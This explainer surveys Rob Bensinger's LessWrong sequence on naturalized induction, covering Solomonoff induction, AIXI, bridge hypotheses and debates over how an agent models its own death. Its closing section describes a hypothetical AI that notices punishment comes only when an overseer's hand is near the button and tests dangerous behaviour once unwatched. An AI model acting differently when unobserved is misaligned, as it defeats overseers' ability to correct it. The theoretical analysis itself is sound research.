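# Rob Bensinger's Naturalized Induction Sequence

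## The five posts and the theory of ideal prediction they question

Naturalized induction is the open problem in AI theory of defining a learning method for a reasoner that treats itself as part of the world it is learning about. Rob Bensinger set out the problem in five posts on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, between December 2013 and March 2014. He wrote them for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that researches AI safety. In *Naturalized Induction*, the page that collects the posts, Bensinger (2020) asks for an algorithm that predicts accurately from data while treating itself, its data and its hypotheses as "reducible to its physical posits", the things that exist according to its own theory of the world.

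Induction here means inference from past data to future data. In the usual mathematical treatment, a reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses and gives each one a prior, its probability before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the data well and lowers the others. The hypotheses need not mention the reasoner. This omission is harmless for an astronomer predicting an eclipse, since the eclipse does not depend on the astronomer's brain. But a robot predicting what its camera will show tomorrow runs on a battery-powered chip, and when the battery dies, both the predictions and the camera stop. Someone might also damage the chip or add memory to it. To foresee such events, the robot needs hypotheses in which its own reasoning is one physical process among others. Bensinger objects that Solomonoff induction, the best-developed mathematical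 theory of prediction, does not supply them.

### How the posts came about

The ideas came in large part from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, records his plan to describe a batch of open problems as fast as possible, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft". According to a note under *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, the first of the five posts, Yudkowsky wrote out the problem on Facebook and answered questions there for several hours. Bensinger then structured and drafted the series, Yudkowsky and others commented heavily on the drafts, and a MIRI colleague coordinated the work. The stated aim was to write up open problems "using as little Eliezer-time as possible". In the last post, a dialogue, the character who speaks for Bensinger admits to "channeling Yudkowsky's arguments, and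 supplying some of my own".

In order of posting, the five are:

- 23 December 2013: *Building Phenomenological Bridges* introduces bridge hypotheses, an agent's revisable beliefs about how its data correspond to physical states of the world.
- 25 January 2014: *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* takes up readers' doubts about whether an agent really needs them, and leans towards saying that it does.
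- 18 February 2014: in *Bridge Collapse* (2014), Bensinger describes the standard model of an agent and its environment and the ways in which a physical agent departs from it.
- 2 March 2014: *Solomonoff Cartesianism* brings the complaint against Solomonoff induction and against AIXI, the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter built on it.
- 18 March 2014: in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), Bensinger debates an invented defender of AIXI, Xia, who offers one repair after another.

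The collected sequence puts *Bridge Collapse* second and *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* third, as does LessWrong's wiki entry on naturalized induction. This was probably the original plan, because the first post ends by announcing *Bridge Collapse* as the next post. The January post, which answers readers' points, seems to have come out before it.

The series had the working title "Artificial Naturalism". In the comments on *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger said that the last couple of posts would cover how to formalize "world", given that an agent's hypotheses ought to look like worlds it could live in and not like programs sending it messages. Bensinger planned to use the March posts to deal with attempts to rescue Solomonoff induction, then leave it behind and explore possible solutions. In a reply under *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, he also put off indexical knowledge (knowledge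 of who, where and when one is) to "a few posts down the line". None of these later discussions appeared in the sequence, which stops at five posts. It describes a problem at length and sketches one ingredient of an answer.

### Alice and Everett

The theory that Bensinger questions starts from a simple model of an agent, which Hutter called the cybernetic agent model after the systems that control theory studies. Bensinger explains it with two Turing machines, abstract computers that follow a finite list of rules for reading and writing symbols on endless tapes. One machine, Alice, is the agent somebody wants to build, and the other, Everett, represents everything else that matters to Alice's success.

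Each machine has an input tape, a work tape and an output tape, which Alice uses to perceive, think and act, respectively. When Everett writes a bit (a 0 or a 1) on its output tape, the bit appears on Alice's input tape, and vice versa. The machines take turns. At the start they differ only in their programs.

Suppose Alice's program allows for four ways Everett might behave and gives each a prior of 25%. Alice outputs a 1, and Everett answers with a 1.

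| Hypothesis about Everett | Prior | Predicted answer to a 1 | Probability after Everett answers 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 0 | 25% | 0 | 0% |
| Always outputs 1 | 25% | 1 | 50% |
| Repeats Alice's bit | 25% | 1 | 50% |
| Reverses Alice's bit | 25% | 0 | 0% |

Two hypotheses predicted the wrong answer and are ruled out. The other two predicted the right one with equal confidence, so they share the probability equally. Alice could find out which of them is true by outputting a 0, since one predicts that the answer will be 1 and the other that it will be 0. Whether the test is worthwhile depends on Alice's goal. If the program selects whichever output is most likely to be answered with a 1, Alice will output 1 forever, because both remaining hypotheses predict that a 1 will be answered with a 1, and outputting a 0 could only lower the chance of that answer.

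This Alice fails when none of her hypotheses is true. If Everett's program alternates between 1 and 0 regardless of its input, the second answer refutes both of her remaining hypotheses, and Bayes' rule has no others to update. The natural remedy is to enlarge her hypothesis space, the set of possibilities to which she can assign nonzero probability. According to Bensinger, researchers in this tradition look for the program that would let Alice do well against as wide a range of Everetts as possible. They ignore how long Alice takes to compute an answer, since Everett will always wait.

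### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff had gone most of the way in the 1960s, for the simpler case of a reasoner that only predicts and does not act. Solomonoff induction takes as its hypotheses all the programs that could be producing the data. Fix a universal Turing machine U, a machine that can run any program, and let x be the string of bits seen so far. The weight that Solomonoff's method gives to x is

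M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over every program p for which the output of U begins with x.

Here |p| is the length of the program p in bits. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is the weight of x with a 1 added to the end, divided by the weight of x alone. Each extra bit of length halves a program's contribution to the weight. If a 10-bit program and a 13-bit program both fit the data and disagree about what comes next, the shorter one counts for eight times as much. This is a precise form of the old advice to prefer simple explanations, with simplicity measured by the length of the shortest code.

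A program's weight halves with each added bit because the number of possible strings doubles, and the weights must add up to a finite number. Halving would not be enough if every string counted as a program, since each length would then contribute a total weight of 1 and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. The theory therefore uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another. Some programs print a few bits and then compute forever without printing any more, so the probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1.

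Solomonoff's method is highly regarded because there is a limit on its total error. The surprise at each bit is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave it, so a bit predicted with certainty has zero surprise and a coin toss has one bit. The surprises over a whole string x add up to −log₂ M(x). Suppose some program of 1,000 bits prints the sequence being predicted. That program fits the data however long x grows, so its term always stays in the sum that defines M(x), and M(x) never falls below 2^(−1000). The total surprise is therefore at most 1,000 bits, even over an endless sequence. A rival that predicted every bit with certainty from the start would have a total of zero, so Solomonoff induction's total surprise exceeds the rival's by at most 1,000 bits. A similar bound holds against every computable predictor, including probabilistic ones, and depends on the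 length of the rival's program. The bound limits the sum of the errors but doesn't determine when they occur.

No computable predictor can match this guarantee. For any computable predictor A, someone can write a program B that simulates A and always prints the bit to which A assigns the lower probability. Another program, C, can simulate B and so predict it perfectly. As B prints more bits, the gap between A's total error and C's grows without limit. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem only because no program can simulate it. Computing M(x) exactly would require determining, for every program, whether it will ever print x, and no general procedure can do that.

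The choice of machine U remains open, and a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. This has a limited effect on prediction, because a translator between the two machines has a fixed length, and the choice of machine can add no more than that length to the total surprise.

### AIXI and AIXItl

AIXI is an agent that uses Solomonoff's predictor. At each time step, it receives two numbers from the environment, an observation and a reward. The observation can be large enough to encode a webcam image. Hutter likes to think of the reward as coming from a human who presses a button when AIXI does well. AIXI discards every program that predicted a different observation or reward, rescales the weights of the remaining programs, and outputs an action. The environment then responds with the next observation and reward. If the first observation is 1 and the first reward is 0, for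 example, AIXI permanently discards every program that predicted a first observation of 0 or a first reward other than 0.

The programs differ from Solomonoff's in one respect. Each takes AIXI's actions as its input and prints observations and rewards as its output, so AIXI can work out what each program predicts for actions it has not taken. Write a₁, o₁ and r₁ for the first action, observation and reward, k for the present cycle and m for the last cycle that AIXI cares about. A possible history of actions, observations and rewards up to cycle m has the weight

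W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ,

where ℓ(q) is the length of q. The action that AIXI takes in cycle k is

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ, rₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · W.

The expression is easiest to read from the right. Each possible future has a total reward, rₖ + … + rₘ, and the formula multiplies that total by the weight of the programs that would produce that future. The sums average over what the environment might send back. Each "max" picks the best action at a later step, given what AIXI would have seen by then, and "arg max" selects the present action with the highest resulting value. Alice went on outputting 1 because of this same calculation, with four equally weighted hypotheses in place of infinitely many programs and a reward of 1 for every 1 received.

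In a 2005 passage that *The Problem with AIXI* quotes, Hutter argues that AIXI is "the most intelligent environment-independent system possible", in a sense his book goes on to define. Later work weakened such claims for reasons unrelated to Bensinger's. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proved that the reassuring result about the choice of machine does not carry over from prediction to action. A pure predictor sees the next bit whatever it believes, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions. If its prior makes some action look disastrous, it may never try that action and so never find out whether it is. AIXI explores too little to escape this problem, so the bias of its prior can last indefinitely, and some universal priors make it misbehave badly. Adding a separate drive to explore eases the problem, as does making the agent optimistic about what it has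 not tried.

AIXI is uncomputable, like the predictor inside it. Hutter also defined a computable relative, AIXItl. It considers decision programs at most l bits long that take at most t steps per tick, searches for proofs about them, and follows the best one it can find. AIXItl itself takes on the order of t·2^l steps per tick. If l is only 1,000 bits, that is more than 10^300 steps, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

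### Why criticize a machine that nobody can build

Bensinger does not fault AIXI for being uncomputable. Perfect Bayesian reasoning is also infeasible for most real problems, yet it helps explain why some practical methods work and others fail. Solomonoff induction could do the same for learning in general, as a standard for judging human and artificial reasoners, provided it would give the right answers if it could be run. Bensinger denies that it would. *The Problem with AIXI* calls it "Cartesian" because it has no way to identify its own computations with any process in the world it models. If that is right, more computing power will not fix the problem, and closer approximations to AIXI will reproduce it more faithfully.

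Yudkowsky separately objected to such approximations on the grounds that much of intelligence consists in computing things efficiently, and a search through all programs teaches little about that. But Yudkowsky still thought Hutter's work worth refuting. In a comment on *Bridge Collapse*, Yudkowsky judged Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, another theorist of universal AI, to be much closer to describing a clean, naturalistic AI with unlimited computing power than Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's self-modifying program, was to AIXI. Programs like Eurisko rewrite themselves ad hoc, so nobody can say which of their properties will last. In the same thread, Bensinger thought an agent modelled on AIXI would probably be too poor at reasoning about itself to become dangerous, but worried that it was a "shiny object" for talented researchers who cared about clean and transparent designs. While they were busy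 with it, someone with a sloppier method might build powerful AI first.

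## Bridge hypotheses: how an agent connects its data to a physical world

The sequence's one ingredient of an answer is the bridge hypothesis, which the first post introduces with a puzzle about colours. An agent called Cai sees cyan (C), yellow (Y) and magenta (M) in the order

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

and has to predict the next group of four. Solomonoff induction would look for short programs that print this string. Cai starts from a picture of a world and of its own place in it.

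Cai believes that it lives in a closed 3×3 grid, where each tile is black, white or grey. The grid is a cellular automaton in which fixed laws determine each tile's new state at every tick from the previous states of the tiles that share an edge with it. Cai takes itself to be the black tile in the centre, so it can sense only the four tiles next to it and has to infer the corners. Since the colours come in fours, Cai guesses that each group shows those four tiles in the order south, west, north, east.

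### Two hypotheses that fit the same colours

Cai still needs a key that matches colours to shades. In Hypothesis A, a black tile looks cyan, a white tile looks yellow and a grey tile looks magenta, whatever the direction. Hypothesis B uses the same key, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as a black one would.

| Tick | Colours seen | Tiles under A (S, W, N, E) | Tiles under B (S, W, N, E) |
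|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | black, white, white, grey | black, white, white, grey |
| 2 | CYYY | black, white, white, white | black, white, white, white |
| 3 | CYCM | black, white, black, grey | black, white, grey, grey |
| 4 | CYYY | black, white, white, white | black, white, white, white |

Both hypotheses account for every colour so far. Among the tiles Cai can see, they differ only over the northern one at tick 3, but this makes a large difference to the laws. Under A, two white tiles change at the same moment, the northern one to black and the other to grey. The northern tile then turns white again, while the southern black tile stays black throughout. A's laws need extra conditions to explain these differences. Under B, both changing tiles turn grey, every visible grey tile turns white one tick later, and no visible black tile ever changes. B therefore has simpler physics, but its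 key needs an exception.

A and B also predict different colours for Cai's next observations. Cai saw CYYY at tick 2 and again at tick 4. CYCM followed the first time, but it need not follow again, because the unseen corners may have changed in between. A and B fill in those corners differently and apply different laws to them, so the two worlds diverge when Bensinger runs them forward.

A bridge hypothesis, or "phenomenological bridge hypothesis" in full, connects an agent's data to a physical world. Bensinger uses "phenomenology" as a general term for an agent's models of its own introspected experiences. Cai can assign and revise the probability of a bridge hypothesis. If the next group of colours matches Hypothesis A's prediction and contradicts Hypothesis B's, Cai rejects B's combination of physics and bridge, but the same bridge might still fit the data when combined with different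 physics.

### What a bridge should cost

Until that next group arrives, Cai can only compare the two hypotheses by simplicity, and one has simpler physics while the other has a simpler bridge. Bensinger warns against favouring either kind of simplicity too strongly. If an agent doesn't penalise complicated bridges, it can believe that the universe consists of a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. One commenter reached a similar result with a rock that encodes a whole mind under a bizarre enough code. If bridges have to be extremely simple, the agent will conclude that the world is a series of objects shaped just like its own sensations. The bridge is then trivial (a thing exists whenever someone experiences it), but the physics has to contain every detail of every sensation.

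Bensinger gave no formula for this trade-off. The following rule and its numbers are invented, purely as an illustration. Let p be the length in bits of a hypothesis's physics, b the length of its bridge, and c the price of a bridge bit relative to a physics bit. The prior weight of the hypothesis is then

2^(−(p + c·b)).

The last four columns give the total cost, p + c·b, at four different prices. The lowest cost has the highest weight.

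| Hypothesis | p | b | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 72 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 127 |
| Single apricot | 2 | 40 | 2 | 42 | 82 | 802 |
| World shaped like sensations | 40 | 1 | 40 | 41 | 42 | 60 |

The ranking of the four hypotheses depends on c, the penalty for each bit of complexity in the bridge relative to a bit in the world. When c is 0, the apricot hypothesis ranks first. When c is 1, B's total penalty is two bits smaller than A's, so B has four times A's weight. When c is 2, A has twice B's weight. When c is 20, the hypothesis of a world shaped like sensations ranks first. The past colours don't change the ratios between the hypotheses, because all four fit them perfectly. The agent's designer has to choose c, and a bad choice can make an absurd theory look like the best one.

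*Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* acknowledges the danger of penalizing bridge hypotheses too much or too little relative to physical hypotheses. In the closing dialogue, AIXI's defender Xia complains that nobody has shown mathematically that a prior favouring simple universes and simple bridges would lead to better results. Bensinger's character calls this "a completely reasonable worry at this point". The posts don't settle how to trade off simplicity in the universe against simplicity in the bridge.

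### Bridges to the agent's own hardware

Cai needs a bridge because colours and tiles are different types of thing in its reasoning. Tiles have places in the grid and obey laws, while patches of colour have places in Cai's visual field and are its evidence about which grid it is probably in. Cai cannot derive "magenta" from calculations about tiles without a rule that specifies what a grey tile looks like. Bensinger sees the same mismatch behind the "hard problem" of consciousness, the puzzle of how physical processes could give rise to experience. Choosing a bridge hypothesis is a more general problem, since it also arises for a machine that has data but no consciousness.

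Besides data from its sensors, an agent might have an inner sense of how much memory it is using. A reading from this sense would be evidence that the universe contains a copy of the agent with at least that much memory. Bridges can also connect decisions to movements. Some bridges claim identity, for example that a certain sensation is identical to a certain physical state. People had to discover their own bridges of this kind. Aristotle thought that the brain cooled the blood, and it took dissection and microscopes to show that the brain does the thinking.

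Cai's picture of itself as one black tile cannot be complete either, because a uniform tile has no room for complex reasoning. In *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger redraws Cai as a 3×3 block in the middle of a 9×9 grid, with finer patterns inside the tiles to carry out its computations. Suppose the block has a sensor only on its left side and a motor only on its right, and Cai wants as many grey tiles in the world as possible. If Cai has a bridge from its colour experiences to the left-hand tile, it can infer that if that tile breaks, its beliefs will stop tracking the world, it will choose its actions poorly, and there will be fewer grey tiles. Cai therefore has a reason to protect its sensor, although no programmer told it to. The same reasoning applies to the parts of its body that hold its goals or memories.

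A good bridge hypothesis also has to predict when there will be no data at all. Cai should be able to consider a world in which an anvil crushes its sensor and the colours stop. It cannot learn this from experience, because a destroyed agent cannot update its beliefs. Bensinger noted in a comment on *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* that any correct belief about one's own death has to be a prediction made beforehand.

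### Fixed bridges and missing ones

Alice, the agent that trades bits with Everett, also has a bridge, the rule that she reads whatever bit he writes. But this rule is a bridge axiom, which she can neither doubt nor revise. It works as long as Everett can only send her bits. If he can rewrite her memory or smash her tape, she has no hypothesis that describes what is happening.

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger says that AIXI has a fixed bridge of this sort. He writes that Cai, with the same limitation, could still work out which arrangements of tiles go with which sequences of colours. But it could not ask whether the tile to its left is the same thing as the leftmost quadrant of its visual field, or consider that an upgrade might make it smell its surroundings instead of seeing them.

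In the comments on *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger pointed out that programmers at the start of the twentieth century might have built an AI that could think only of arrangements of atoms, and asked which of today's assumptions ought to be revisable hypotheses instead of fixed axioms. He did not want to make everything revisable, because humans have to check an AI's prior before they switch it on, and this becomes harder as the hypotheses it allows get stranger. An AI might therefore need a narrower hypothesis space than a person has, at least in some respects. The set of bridge hypotheses likewise has to be large enough to describe damage and upgrades but small enough for someone to judge whether the prior over it is sensible.

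An agent can also go wrong by treating everything as the same type of thing. *Bridge Collapse* opens with TALE-SPIN, a 1970s program that made up stories by working out how characters would respond to problems. In one story, Henry Ant goes to the river for a drink, slips and falls in. His friend Bill Bird rescues him, but the story ends with "Gravity drowned." The programmers had reused the rules for characters who carry or pull one another, so the program treated falling as gravity moving somebody to a new place. The program therefore placed gravity in the river with Henry, and it had no record that gravity could swim or had any friends to rescue it.

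TALE-SPIN did not distinguish laws from characters, while a Cartesian agent separates its data from the world too completely. Bensinger wants an agent to treat data and physical things as different types but connect them closely. Such an agent would never consider how much a string of bits weighs, but it could consider the hypothesis that some state of its hardware is that string.

### Whether an agent could do without bridges

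Bensinger calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward" and considers getting rid of them in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* Permanently separating physical hypotheses from bridge hypotheses looks suspiciously like the dualism the series attacks. A framework that works for one kind of brain might also fail when the agent extends its visual system onto new hardware and has new kinds of experiences. And if the world is purely physical, it seems that an agent that fully understands it should end up with beliefs that look just like the world, with no separate category for its sensations.

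Bensinger answers that perceptions and beliefs do different jobs in learning: perceptions cause updates, and beliefs are what get updated. Without beliefs, Cai, his example agent, would watch colours forever and never expect anything. Without perceptions, its beliefs about the world would never change. If it had both but no bridge between them, it would collect data without using them to update its beliefs. An agent can need both even if there is only one kind of stuff, just as having only one Earth to walk on doesn't make one leg the best number for walking. Reductionism limits what an agent may believe about the world, but it doesn't determine how the agent should organize its beliefs.

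The argument shows that data must affect beliefs somehow, but not that the connection has to be a separate kind of hypothesis. A commenter on the first post observed that Cai could write each hypothesis as a single program that predicts colours, and that the predictions would be the same with or without a bridge inside it. On this view the bridge is only a convenience. The commenter has a point about pure prediction, because setting c = 1 in the invented rule above makes only the total length matter, not where the physics ends and the bridge begins. But Cai also wants grey tiles, so it has to know which part of the program describes tiles and which part describes how they look. Otherwise it may settle for making the world look grey.

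### The dispute over updateless decision theory

The only approach Bensinger knew of that might avoid bridges was updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses a whole policy by its logical consequences across possible worlds. UDT avoids bridges drastically, by having no hypotheses for data to update. Bensinger said he did not understand UDT well enough to judge it. Wei Dai, who devised it, and Vladimir Slepnev, who helped develop it, argued in the comments that it needs no special bridges.

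Slepnev explained how this would work. Suppose the agent considers just one possible world, a program that runs a cellular automaton containing a computer that runs the agent. The agent isn't told which part of the automaton is the computer, or what a transistor is. But it has an exact description of its own program, which is possible because a program can contain a complete copy of its own source code. It then tries to prove theorems of the form "if my program turns inputs into outputs in this way, the world program will behave in that way". To prove such a theorem, it has to find events in the automaton that depend on one another just as its outputs depend on its inputs, and in doing so it finds its own hardware.

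Wei Dai compared this with ordinary uses of mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no physical computer searching for a counterexample will ever find one, but to apply the theorem to a particular machine, one needs to know whether the machine is running that search. An agent's decision is also a logical fact about what some algorithm outputs, and the agent needs to know which physical systems run that algorithm to foresee the decision's effects. Dai argued that any general intelligence has to handle this kind of uncertainty anyway, so agents and their experiences need no separate bridge hypotheses. Dai also suggested that Bensinger might be spending a lot of time on a solved problem.

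Yudkowsky replied that UDT might settle one aspect of naturalized induction, which he found exciting, but that it left several questions open, including what prior over universes to use, how an agent recognizes computations equivalent to its own, and how it reasons about a world too large to simulate atom by atom. Dai agreed that the prior was unsolved. He expected much of this to follow from a good theory of logical uncertainty, which would assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. Yudkowsky thought such a theory would resemble the core of probability theory, with most of the practical content still to be filled in. Dai considered it enough of a solution to reduce a problem to another that researchers must solve anyway. Bensinger objected that merging two problems is progress only if the result is easier to solve or provides new insight.

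Yudkowsky and Dai's most concrete disagreement was about sensors. Yudkowsky's written version of UDT selects the best mapping from sequences of sensory inputs to actions, which assumes that somebody has already decided what counts as an input. Dai saw no problem with this, because a preprocessor could convert the sensory data to a standard digital format. Yudkowsky then asked what happens when the agent adds a sensor whose data the old mapping doesn't cover. The agent could treat adding the sensor as building a successor, but how an agent can justify trusting a successor was an open problem. An agent that could revise its bridge hypotheses could instead decide to treat some new events in its memory as observations. This seems to be the strongest argument for bridge hypotheses in the exchange, although nobody had written down an agent that could do it.

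UDT has a related difficulty with goals. *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* explains that the theory originally defined preferences over the histories of particular world programs. Since nobody knows the true physics, this approach would need a way to identify humans, or even paperclips, in the history of an arbitrary program. So even if UDT can find itself in an unfamiliar physics without a bridge, it still needs a way to find the things it cares about. The choice of prior is also disputed, and not only for UDT. A later discussion, *In defense of open minded UDT*, includes the example of a Bayesian agent that never eats an apple because it is confident enough in a God who rewards people after death for not eating them. A reasonable prior would prevent this, but "reasonable" still needs to be defined.

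### Whether a bridge is only another lens

A reader of *The Problem with AIXI* doubted that bridges solve anything. In the reader's example, AIXI holds a magnifying glass in front of its camera and everything turns upside down. AIXI checks that the floor is still beneath it and the lights are still overhead, and concludes that the glass flips the image. It now has a hypothesis about how the world relates to what it sees, but it is still Cartesian. The reader asked why a hypothesis about a retina should be any different from one about reading glasses. If there are several filters between the world and the data, the reader also wanted to know what makes some of them internal and where the "self" comes in.

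Bensinger answers part of this in the posts. A lens changes the data on their way to the agent, whereas a bridge can also identify the data with a physical state, and it can extend to the agent's memories and goals, which don't pass through a lens. Cai could therefore work out that breaking a certain tile would change what it wants, which no hypothesis about filters would tell it. Bensinger regards the boundary between agent and environment as practical, often fuzzy and liable to move, so there may be no sharp line between a retina and a pair of glasses where the filters become internal. But the reader also asked what in the hypothesis marks one end of the bridge as the agent. Bensinger does this for Cai by stating which tiles are Cai, and he gives no general rule by which an agent could find its own tiles.

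## The case against AIXI and its defenders' replies

Bensinger objects to AIXI's bridge axiom, the fixed rule that whatever AIXI senses is the output of some environment program. AIXI can consider different programs but can't change the rule, so none of its hypotheses can treat its own reasoning as a physical process inside the world it models. This separation is called "Cartesian" after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances.

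Xia, the fictional defender of AIXI in *The Problem with AIXI*, replies that AIXI only lacks data. Somebody could fit AIXItl, the computable version, with a scanner that reports the state of each of its transistors as a 0 or a 1. Bensinger answers that AIXItl would learn to predict the scanner's readings without learning that its future choices depend on those transistors. This is because each later "max" in AIXI's equation assumes that AIXI will still be there to choose, whatever has happened to the hardware. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki article *Anvil Problem*, this assumption is wrong for any real machine, which can malfunction, change or break.

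This objection is separate from the fact that AIXI is uncomputable. AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, and no program computes AIXI, so it can't contain a complete model of itself. AIXItl is also too large to be on its own list of hypotheses. Xia observes that this may not matter much, because a small program can hold generalizations about bigger ones, as a brain can think about a galaxy. But AIXI would still have the fixed rule even if it could model itself completely. In a comment under the dialogue, Bensinger wrote that AIXI can entertain "every physical hypothesis, but not every indexical hypothesis", meaning that it can consider every way the world might be but not every place it might occupy in that world.

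Wyeth and Hutter (2025) agree in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI is a Cartesian dualist. They compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't suppose that the game is simulating the player. How much harm this does remains in dispute. In his fourth post, Bensinger describes three symptoms: AIXI can't foresee its own death, it cares only about its own inputs, and it has no reason to improve itself. Each symptom needs its own argument because, as Bensinger warns, an agent can have any of these faults without being Cartesian, and can be Cartesian without having them.

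### The anvil and the halting argument

Suppose AIXI runs on a robot in a laboratory, and its designers let it plan its own experiments because it has solved so many scientific problems. For its next experiment, it drops an anvil on itself. According to Bensinger, AIXI considers what it might see and what rewards it might receive after the impact, but never considers that its input may stop.

Bensinger argues that adding programs that halt would not solve the problem, because AIXI would give them too little weight. Let p be the shortest program that fits all the data so far and goes on printing. Let p′ be a program that does the same until a falling anvil fills the camera's view, and then halts. p′ needs extra instructions to recognise the anvil and to stop. If these take 20 bits (an invented figure), p has 2^20 times the weight of p′, or about a million times. Both programs fit the past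 data, so that data can't change the ratio. The lack of data after the impact would refute p, but AIXI would already have been destroyed and couldn't update.

Xia suggests a special DEATH symbol instead. Programs could print a 2 as well as a 0 or a 1, and the designers would delete every program in which anything but another 2 follows a 2. Bensinger gives the same answer as before, that a history of only 0s and 1s gives AIXI no reason to favor a longer program with the extra rule. Xia then points out that Solomonoff induction can sometimes predict an endless blank. After 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, one of the best guesses is 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger grants this but replies that a robot's memories don't count down to its death in such a regular pattern. All of its earlier runs of zeros and all of its punishments ended, so past injuries would not lead it to predict that the next one will end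 its experience forever.

The weak point of the halting argument is its assumption that a program needs no extra instructions to keep printing. A program might simulate the whole laboratory and print each new pulse in the wire from the robot's camera. When the simulated anvil crushes the camera, the pulses end, so the program stops printing without any special instruction. To keep printing, it would need an extra rule specifying what AIXI sees without a camera. A commenter on the dialogue similarly objected that false predictions about AIXI's destruction require treating one piece of matter as an exception to physics. Another commenter replied that every useful program already has to single out that piece of matter to find AIXI's input.

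Both commenters have a point, because the result depends on how the program reads the wire. A program that prints the next pulse stalls after the anvil, while one that prints 1 if there is current and 0 if not produces zeros forever. The choice of universal machine determines which program is shorter, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* showed that AIXI's behaviour can depend heavily on that choice. Bensinger's claim that the shortest program will *always* carry on is therefore too strong.

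The zeros may even be enough to keep AIXI from destroying itself. Bensinger posted comments from three anonymous AIXI specialists, and the first saw no real difference between receiving nothing and receiving a fixed observation, such as "black", with a fixed reward. AIXI considers every computable possibility, including that an anvil leads to blackness and the lowest possible reward forever. If it gives that possibility enough weight, it will leave the anvil alone, even if it has no concept of death.

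### Death as missing probability

AIXI did not need a DEATH symbol in the first place, because its standard prior already includes programs that print for a while and then compute forever in silence. Bensinger mentions them in a note to the fourth post, but only as a technical complication. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, made them the basis of a definition. Let h be the history so far, a the action that the agent has just taken and ν its model of the environment. The probability of death at this step is

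L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a), summed over every possible next percept e,

where a percept is an observation together with a reward. If only two percepts are possible and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the missing 0.1 is the probability that no percept comes. The agent chooses each action in response to the latest percept, so without one it never acts again.

Martin and colleagues proved that a reward-maximizing agent values every policy exactly as it would if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero. This supports the anonymous specialist's view that silence and a fixed blank are equivalent, provided the fixed reward is zero. It also contradicts Bensinger's statement that AIXI's hypothesis space doesn't include its own death.

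Because death is worth 0, subtracting the same amount from every reward can change whether an agent chooses to live. Suppose an agent can either die now or live for ten more steps with a reward of 0.5 at each. Living is worth 5, so it chooses to live. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −5, so it chooses to die. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such a shift makes no difference because every policy loses the same amount. Martin and colleagues proved the general result for an agent that already knows the true environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that brings certain, immediate death, as long as some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent destroys itself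 once it is capable enough to do so, though they add that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk.

AIXI has to learn the true environment, and the results about this learning favour Bensinger. Each risky environment has a safe counterpart, which scales up the probabilities of the percepts until they sum to 1. If every step carries a 10% chance of death, then each time AIXI survives a step, the weight of the true, risky environment relative to its safe counterpart is multiplied by 0.9. After 22 steps, this relative weight is about a tenth of its starting value. Only AIXI's death could count in favour of the risky environment, and AIXI can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues proved that, on the sequence of actions AIXI takes, its estimate of the chance of death goes to zero whatever the true chance is.

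AIXI can still believe that actions it has never tried would kill it. In one example, it can take an action that is always safe or jump off a cliff. Because AIXI never jumps, it sees the same things whether or not the jump would be deadly, so its belief that jumping would kill it doesn't weaken. It becomes more confident that it will survive only when it takes risks and survives them.

Bensinger contrasts AIXI with people, who see others die and draw conclusions about themselves. One commenter proposed giving several AIXItl machines the same opportunity, with cameras, mirrors and access to one another's streams of observations and rewards. The simplest explanation of all the streams together might be that the same laws produce them. If an anvil then fell on one machine and the rest read garbage from it, they would have a reason to stay away from anvils. This seems plausible for machines that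 have never been in danger. But watching others die can't reverse the drift that Martin and colleagues proved, because the safe counterpart predicts the others' deaths just as well as the risky environment does. To prevent the drift, an agent would need a prior that heavily penalizes the hypothesis "everything like me can die except me". AIXI's prior penalizes it only slightly, since one short, general instruction turns a computable risky environment into its safe counterpart.

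### Fear as a substitute for understanding

Xia's other proposals leave AIXI's model of the world unchanged and use punishment to train it to avoid danger. A human with a punishment button could lower its reward as it lifts the anvil or walks towards a volcano. Solomonoff induction generalizes very well, so after eight such punishments AIXI should recognize a ninth danger without another one.

Bensinger replies that the lessons teach AIXI only what its programmers consider deadly, so it has no fear of an exotic threat that it expects them to miss. It might also suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom of the cliff, and small punishments near the edge would not stop it from finding out. Deterring it would take an expected punishment about as large as all the reward it could still earn, and fear of that punishment might then dominate everything AIXI does. AIXI will also notice that punishments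 come only when a hand is near the button, so it has good reason to test the edge again once the hand is gone. The programmers also can't simply forbid dangerous places if they want AIXI to rescue mountain climbers.

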